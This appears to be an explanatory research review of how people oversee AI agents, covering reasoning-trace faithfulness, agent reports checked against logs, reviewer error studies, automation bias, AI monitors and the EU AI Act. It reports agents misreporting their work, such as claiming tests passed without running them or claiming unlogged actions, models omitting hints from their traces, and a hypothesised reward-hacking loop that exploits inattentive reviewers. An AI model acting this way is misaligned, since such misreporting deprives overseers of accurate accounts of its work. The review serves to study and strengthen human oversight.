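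Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by kind of hint, with models acknowledging 53.9% of the hints that encouraged agreement with the user and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

Even the best of these models left out the hint in about one case in ten, and someone reading the trace would have had no way to notice. However, the test covers only one planted influence on exam questions, so it can't show how accurate a trace is over a long task. A model that acknowledges the hint may still leave out something else.

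An agent's actions are easier to verify than its reasoning, because the software that runs the agent logs each command, file read and edit as it happens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these logs with the plans and final reports that agents wrote in 5,851 sessions with real developers. On average, the claims in a final report matched 9.4% of the logged actions. The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. The model scored about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

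These figures make the reports look worse than they are. A report contained a median of four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all twelve files" would count as covering one edit. Most readers also don't need a line about every file the agent opened. A sparse report is a poor sign that the work needs correcting, because reports were almost equally incomplete whether or not it did. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions left out of the report was only about 1.6 percentage points higher.

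Some reports contained claims that the log didn't support. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. The tests might well have passed if run, but the developer had no evidence of that. Another agent reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no such command.

Nobody knows how common unsupported claims are. An AI model checked claims against the logs and judged 35.3% of them unsupported. A person who checked a sample of 99 found support for 36% of them, while the model found support for 67%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore conclude only that the model's 35.3% figure is probably too low.

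They also examined whether reports resemble the agent's plan more than its actions. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but skip the tests and still report all three steps. All three reported steps match the plan, but only two match the log, so the report's score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log. The median score was zero, and 38.7% of reports scored above zero. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the higher its report tended to score, with a correlation of 0.55.

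Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that reports drift back towards plans the agent has abandoned. Part of this correlation comes from how they calculate the score. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in its report that matches the plan also matches the log, so only agents that depart from their plans can score above zero. The drift may be real, but the correlation exaggerates it.

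### Errors in a list of steps

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find an agent's errors, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had experience with agents. In one study, participants used Magentic-UI's standard display to oversee three tasks at once. Together, the person and the agent produced wrong results for one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

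In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. The study had no condition in which the agent worked alone, so it can't show how many other errors the participants prevented.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's main actions, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements for the answer with a list of the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the study of the standard display, judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each new display.

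| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

The counts follow from the published percentages. On some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

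People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But sensible steps can still produce a wrong answer if the agent carries one out badly, and the flowchart made the sequence of steps more prominent than the details. The checklist drew attention to the result, and one participant liked that it listed what the agent had failed to find. The checklist's lead over the flowchart was six verdicts, but each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, and the checklist's may have been easier.

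In the last study, the researchers added the checklist to the full record and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

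Participants who identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one (*g* = −0.65). Overall accuracy was similar, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the standard one (*g* = 0.18). But when participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 (*g* = 0.85).

The published figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because people rejected no right answers with it, compared with two with the standard display. With so few participants, all these estimates are uncertain. The time saving could be due to chance, and the confidence interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

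The checklist's green ticks may have made people more confident. The researchers added the ticks by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. A checklist built this way can make the agent's mistakes more convincing. Reviewers also can't use it to see whether the agent should have looked somewhere else. One participant could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

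Everyday reviewers would probably catch fewer errors than the participants did. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort for an unimportant task in ordinary life. Doing the task themselves may also have hidden a difference between the displays.

### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can run an agent's code as well as read about it, but they still have to choose a test that would expose the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks for a fictional gym. In each task, a coding agent wrote one function, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it and question the agent. Two of the six functions were correct, two visibly failed the task's automated checks, and two contained a silent defect, an error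 the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

One function added up each gym member's charges. It was supposed to count approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The defective version ignored refunds as well. With some illustrative amounts, three possible tests would give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective code | Does it expose the defect? |
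|---|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 | No |
| Approved charge of $50, cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 | No |
| Approved charge of $50, refund of $50 | $0 | $50 | Yes |

The test with a cancelled charge looks thorough because it covers one of the special rules, but only a test with a refund can reveal this defect. The participant then has to notice that $50 is the wrong total and correct the code. Someone could also find the defect by reading the code.

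Nine of the 12 participants fixed the billing defect, the easiest of the six. Only one fixed the hardest, which was in a function that merged overlapping classes in the same room. The function also merged a class that ended at 10:00 with one that started at 10:00. A test would reveal this only if one class started exactly when another ended.

Across all the tasks, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least something beyond running the required checks. Their efforts failed at different points:

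- In 6 cases, the participant relied on the required checks alone.
- In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work.
- In 5 cases, the participant investigated a plausible problem that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5 cases, the participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it.
- In 4 cases, the participant recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

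The main difficulty was working out what might be wrong. A participant who succeeded on one task noticed that the supplied example didn't test a requirement about capital letters. They wrote a test for it, and the code failed.

Participants were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) in which the defect remained. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at least when comparing ratings from the same person. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed.

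Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the code, and participants may have kept checking because they had already seen something suspicious. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough to find the missed defects.

Python skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of agents made no detectable difference.

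A visible failure may make people check more carefully for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. One good result may be enough to restore people's trust, but the 9.1% comes from six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

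Feedback may have a more lasting effect. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks were relevant, and they were better at recognising a defect when they saw the evidence. Practice might explain some of the improvement, because nobody did the second half without feedback.

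### Before, during or after the work

Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well coding agents could do ordinary scientific tasks. Their observations show that people can miss errors in an agent's method if they review only the finished result. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating the averages for each fly and then combining them. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic test. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's method.

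The same shortcut could easily give a wrong answer on another set of flies. A correct number is not enough in a scientific task, because other researchers need to know that the method would work again.

A reviewer who checks intermediate results can catch such problems before the agent builds on them. In another task at the laboratory, the agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't alternate, the data were wrong before the classification began.

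This quick check can miss a shift of one video frame. Python numbers the first item in a list as 0, while MATLAB numbers it as 1. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame, but the code still runs and the plot looks plausible. A well-chosen check can catch many errors with little effort, but the reviewer needs to know which errors it can't catch.

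*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an agent that runs inside Microsoft Excel and pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. The user sees the formula, the cells it affects and an explanation. They can ask a question, correct that step, or try a different approach without losing the original. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can review the formula instead of 500 separate changes.

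Sixteen people did one financial task with PISTA and one with a simpler version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. They completed 53% of the requirements with PISTA and 50% with the simpler version. Participants and the tool identified an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 with the simpler version. The study provides no good evidence that PISTA affected success, but it could easily have missed a real effect because the sample was small and participants differed greatly.

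PISTA did help people understand what the agent had done. When participants explained the agent's work afterwards, they mentioned an average of 4.38 relevant points, such as a step, a formula or a reason for a change, compared with 2.94 for the simpler version. They also felt more in control and could correct the agent with shorter instructions. These benefits matter to someone who has to maintain the spreadsheet or defend its figures to a colleague.

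Participants also trusted PISTA more, although they completed about the same share of the requirements. Sabouri and colleagues regard this trust as earned because participants had checked the work. That may be partly true, but one participant said trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". People who approve each step may also become attached to a result they helped produce.

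Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards isn't enough. Their experiment doesn't test that claim, because it compared PISTA with a bare summary rather than with a good display for reviewing finished work, such as the linked checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed. PISTA also differed from the simpler version in several ways, so some of its benefits may have come from showing formulas clearly, which a display of finished work could also do.

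Involvement also takes time that people hoped to save by using an agent. Eight of the 12 people in the study of Magentic-UI's standard display wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, which is impossible if it pauses at every important step. Pausing makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo or when the user needs to understand the result in detail. For a task that the agent can easily repeat, reviewing the finished work may be enough.

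People can also prevent errors by giving better instructions at the start, but the biologists disagreed about how much of the method to put in their prompts. A short prompt left the agent to make its own assumptions. A long prompt, with intermediate steps and helper code, took more work to write, and the agent's success then showed less about what it could do unaided. In one small test, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long prompt cost more to run.

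Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows how these problems arise in practice, but not how often. The laboratory was evaluating agents rather than relying on them for its research, so its members had unusually good reasons to look closely. Busy scientists who only wanted the result might never have found the error with the fruit flies.

### Pointing to decisions worth checking

Software can help reviewers by pointing out the few decisions that most need their attention, sometimes without sophisticated judgement. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims about results when the log contains no action that could have verified them. For example, a tool could flag "All tests pass" if the agent never ran a test. This check wouldn't catch the silent defects in the gym software, where the tests ran and passed.

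Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI monitors can find less obvious problems. One set of tasks contained 500 software changes that contradicted the software's documentation but passed the existing tests. For instance, a program might accept an answer with a similar meaning when the documentation required an exact match. Another set came from 100 real coding sessions in which a developer had objected to something the agent did. The monitor saw only what happened before the objection and had to identify the decision the developer should have checked.

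The researchers also built a tool that organises the evidence before the monitor reads it. For a coding session, it groups each request with the agent's actions and responses and keeps links to the original record. It uses fixed rules rather than a language model, so it doesn't add another AI-written summary to verify.

With this tool, all eight models tested were better at finding the relevant evidence in the real sessions. Depending on the model, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55% of sessions with the ordinary record and 37 to 61% with the organised evidence. For three of the models, the average success rate with the ordinary record fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The tool added about 11 percentage points in the longest sessions.

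Even the best monitor therefore missed the relevant evidence in about four sessions out of ten. The real sessions include only decisions that a developer noticed and objected to, so the results may not apply to errors developers overlook, where a monitor would be most useful.

Sun and colleagues also added the tool to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on real problems. In one, a model's score had improved because some of its test data had ended up in its training data. In another, a check of an online service had passed by reusing an old response instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed none of the five problems without the tool and all five with it. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate what the tool can do, so the results don't show how often it works.

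These experiments test the AI monitors but not the people who would act on their warnings. Too many warnings would leave reviewers with another long list to read, while too few could give them false confidence in everything the monitor didn't flag, much as people became more confident in the errors they missed when they used the checklist.

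## Why reviewers stop checking

Reviewers miss errors partly because errors are hard to find and partly because reviewers stop looking. They check less when errors are rare, when other work competes for their attention, and when the system has usually been right. Weak incentives and lost skill also reduce checking, but more slowly. A missed error may have few consequences for the reviewer, and people get worse at a task they no longer do. Psychologists studied most of these causes in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed.

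### From control rooms to AI

Bainbridge (1983) described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who operate automated industrial processes. Automation leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. To take over, the operator must be able to diagnose the fault and work the controls. People keep these skills through practice, and automation removes most of that practice.

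Later research on such systems focused on automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that this bias causes. One is an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system didn't alert them. An example is the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who had been watching a film, didn't prevent the collision.

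In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of software that wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat from patients' heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. A developer makes the same kind of error by approving a dangerous command because a coding agent proposed it. Developers also risk errors of omission if they stop checking the agent's work because the tests pass.

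Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether having an automated aid causes errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable, but when it failed, the students who had it responded correctly far less often than those who had only the instruments.

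*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares performance on the same events with and without an automated aid. It attributes the errors of omission to the aid itself rather than to a general tendency towards complacency. The aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, so whether such an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. The same is true of any AI whose work people review.

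The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that professional pilots made these errors too, at a rate of around 55% in simulator scenarios where the information needed to catch the problem was in front of them. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to remember confirming signals that had never appeared. If the same is true of people who review agents, asking them afterwards is a poor way to find out what they checked.

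In a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong directions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. One plausible reason is that a missing alert, unlike a wrong instruction, gives a trained person nothing to question.

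Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that attention plays the central role. Both experts and beginners were affected, and simple practice didn't fix the problem. A person may look away from contradictory evidence, see it but discount it, or look straight at it without taking it in.

### Rare errors and divided attention

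People find it very hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. Bainbridge's paper, as quoted in the 2020 blog post *Ironies of automation*, cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people can't do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely faults.

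An agent's permission requests vary more than a steady gauge does, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly. But few requests deserve refusal. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Of these, 720 went beyond the agent's restricted workspace and would have needed a person's approval under the manual setting. An automated reviewer refused seven of the 720. A person with the same judgement would have approved about 100 requests for every one they refused.

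Reviewers are more likely to stop checking when they have other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises mainly when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People who use agents are usually in that position because they delegate a task in order to do something else. They also have to follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done, and each request from the agent interrupts their other work.

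### Trust built by past success

A run of good results gives people a reason to check less. Kahn and colleagues quote an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested Autopilot in the weeks before the fatal crash. He had become so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with a similar early run of success. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

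| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings without a wrong suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still lost almost 37 percentage points. All of the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop, if any, came from the product's early success.

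*Bias in the Loop*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, describes an experiment that varied how accurate an AI was at the start. Its 2,784 participants checked figures that the AI had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, and accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong. The AI made no mistakes in the first three tables for some participants, and made mistakes in all three for others. The difference had no meaningful effect on how well they performed.

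Three tables may be too few to build or destroy trust. But participants' existing opinions about AI, which some had reported in a survey a week earlier, predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics might lose this advantage with a nearly perfect AI, because being quick to flag errors does more harm when there are few to find.

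AI can mislead doctors even after they have been trained to evaluate it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations.

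Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the partly flawed advice. These averages include the three cases where both groups got the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group chose correctly in only about 62% of the flawed cases.

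The trial probably overstates the harm from following bad advice. Its comparison group received good advice, so even a physician who ignored every flawed recommendation would have been at a disadvantage. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled. Every physician had taken the training course, so the trial also can't show whether the course helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of 72 physicians, in which displaying ratings of the advice's likely accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

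### What checking is worth to the reviewer

A reviewer may also stop checking because it isn't worth the effort. Checking pays the reviewer only if

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from a missed error > cost of checking.

Suppose a check costs the reviewer $2 and catches half of all errors, and each missed error costs the reviewer $100. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × $100 = $5, so it is worth doing. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a check saves an average of $0.50, so it isn't. The break-even error rate is 4%.

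A reviewer may lose much less from a missed error than the organisation does. For example, a missed error might mean a loss of 100 for the reviewer and 1,000 for the employer. If the error rate is 1% and a check catches half of the errors, each check is worth 0.5 to the reviewer and 5 to the employer. The reviewer therefore has good reason to stop checking, even though the employer wants the checks to continue.

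Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the pay needed to keep reviewers consistently vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to a summary published by the business school. An organisation may then sensibly choose to delay adopting the AI, run it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or use a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

In the same example, the cost can rise if the employer can't tell whether anyone checked and pays a bonus for every item that causes no trouble. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who never checks earns the bonus 99% of the time, and one who always checks earns it 99.5% of the time. If the bonus is the reviewer's only incentive, it must be at least 400 per item for that half-percentage-point difference to make up for the effort of checking.

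| AI's error rate | Value of a check to a reviewer who loses 100 per missed error | Cost of a check | Bonus needed per trouble-free item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| 4% | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 2 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 2 | 4,000 |

Paying for caught errors would be far cheaper. At a 1% error rate, the reward would still have to be 400, but a diligent reviewer would earn it only about once in 200 items. The employer would need a way to confirm that each catch was real. It could also plant errors. If it planted them in another 5% of items and penalised misses in the same way, the reviewer would face an error rate of about 6%, and checking would again be worth the reviewer's effort.

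Bastani and Cachon also see an advantage in AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of items overall, but all its errors fall in a recognisable tenth of the items. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so the reviewer has a reason to check those items carefully and can leave the rest alone.

Incentives don't always work as expected. *Bias in the Loop* offered some participants a bonus for high accuracy, which had no meaningful effect, though a larger bonus might have. A small amount of extra effort did matter. Participants who had to type in the correct figure when they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Many review screens have the same imbalance, since approving takes one click and objecting requires explaining what should happen instead.

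Telling people they are responsible may not be enough either. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. The researchers found this correlation afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more inclined both to feel responsible and to check.

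### Lost skill

Over months or years, a reviewer can lose the ability to do the work they are reviewing. Bainbridge noted that physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and keeps correcting. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may start to perform like an inexperienced one.

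A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* provides some of the most direct evidence of skill loss with AI. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

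The doctors were experienced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. But the study was observational, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop. It also measured how well doctors worked with the AI switched off, which bears on Bainbridge's problem of taking over but is only indirect evidence of how well they would notice the AI's mistakes while using it.

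Skill loss may be harder to detect in office work, where nobody switches the AI off. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI. The lawyer can still correct a clause that reads badly, but may no longer notice when an important clause is missing. The article recommends regular practice without AI, similar to the manual flying required of pilots.

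### How people handle an agent's requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of what its coding agent asked to do, and the company later reported 97%. It attributes the high rate to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. OpenAI's Trębacz and colleagues likewise say that users approve commands they don't fully understand, because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

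A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful person will approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them are safe. The automated reviewer in Codex doesn't get tired, and it approves about 99% of the requests it sees.

Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence. Its paid testers refused about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The automated check's results stayed the same, which suggests the later commands weren't harder to recognise. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, though, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline. The testers added very little to the automated check, refusing only six commands that it had allowed.

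Many people turn off some or all permission requests. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", a program that can run any code it is given.

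Experienced users are less likely to approve each action individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the share reaches this higher level at roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

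Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions would increase somewhat anyway, because people who have turned off approval requests can no longer stop an action by refusing one. People who keep using the agent for hundreds of sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The number of interruptions also doesn't show whether people stop the agent at the right moments.

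People also oversee harder work less closely. Among actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, according to Claude's own classification. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. Skipping a check is often harmless, since most of these actions carried little risk and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

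### When excess trust is the wrong diagnosis

People can also trust AI too little. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues compiled, people who disagreed with correct advice usually kept their own wrong answer. In a case involving the US Navy's Aegis weapons system, Kahn and colleagues attribute harm to a bias against the automation. A campaign to make reviewers more suspicious would make such mistakes more common.

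Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it assumes a cause. They write about systems that alert users to possible problems, and argue that many mechanisms can lead a person to miss something the system didn't flag. Organisations that blame every miss on excess trust tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

Romeo and Conti reached a similar view in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a 2025 review of 35 studies. They don't accept excess trust or limited attention as a sufficient explanation, and also point to the reviewer's expertise and knowledge of AI, the work needed to verify an answer, and how complicated the AI's explanation is. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with the gym software fits this view, since most people who missed a silent defect had checked for errors, but not in a way that would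 expose it.

Some reliance is reasonable even when it leads to a mistake. If an alarm catches 95 of every 100 faults, its silence is good evidence that nothing is wrong, and someone who ignored it would waste a lot of time. Researchers who plant an error see only a case where trusting the system led to a mistake. They would also need to know how much checking the stakes justified to call that trust excessive.

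### The argument that oversight wears out the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society apply Bainbridge's argument to agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more material than a person can follow and repeatedly asks for approval, so the person starts relying on shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan. The person also gets less practice at the work itself, and so is least prepared for the rare failures that most need human judgement.

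They also describe how tired reviewers could make the agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's reactions. A tired reviewer might approve a vague plan because it reads well, even though an alert reviewer might refuse it. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which will make the next reviewer less careful. This would be a form of reward hacking that exploits the reviewer's inattention.

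Mitchell and colleagues call this loop a possibility and cite evidence for its separate parts, such as research in which people preferred models that agreed with them too readily. The evidence for lasting harm to reviewers comes largely from people using AI to write or decide, and from developers' descriptions of their own boredom. Their slogan also combines fatigue during a long session, which goes away with rest, with lost skill, which returns only with practice. Someone who reviews an agent in the morning and does the same work by hand in the afternoon might lose very little skill.

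Many of their proposals follow from this distinction. Employers can enforce breaks, share long tasks among several people, schedule regular work without AI, and avoid appointing reviewers who benefit from approving the output. They can also plant known errors, give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining, and watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge staff. They also propose prompts that make reviewers think before approving.

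They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's data gives the objection some support, since experienced users did change how they supervise, but it doesn't show whether they supervise well.

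They partly agree with critics who say better tools will solve the problem. Some of their own proposals are tools, such as one that groups related changes so the reviewer can judge them together. But a better display can't make a reviewer less tired or supply knowledge the reviewer never had.

### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and intervene in the system's operation. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

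High-risk systems include many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that they make up 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 delay them until as late as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

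In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly, and they find no explanation in its history for why it names only automation bias. They also see a mismatch in responsibility. The provider has to enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews and how quickly. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a regulator would have to show that an overseer relied on the system too much, and many decisions have no agreed right answer to compare with.

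Making reviewers aware of the bias is probably a weak remedy. Skitka and colleagues' crews made just as many errors of omission after training about the bias, and the physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning to evaluate AI. The duty to appoint competent overseers and give them real authority may matter more, but even highly qualified people may not be able to do the job alone. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines judges who would have to decide whether to follow each output of a high-risk system, and concludes that the task is too big for them.

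Technology policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are generally unable to do what such policies expect of them. Requiring oversight can then legitimise a flawed algorithm, because a government agency can adopt it, point to the official who reviews its output, and blame that official when something goes wrong. Green proposes that the agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

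Even if Green is right, someone still has to be able to stop a system that is plainly malfunctioning, and a person affected by a decision may need someone to appeal to. Green's criticism applies most strongly when an authority approves a system only because a person will check its results. The authority would then need to know how many errors that person catches in ordinary working conditions, including late in a long session.

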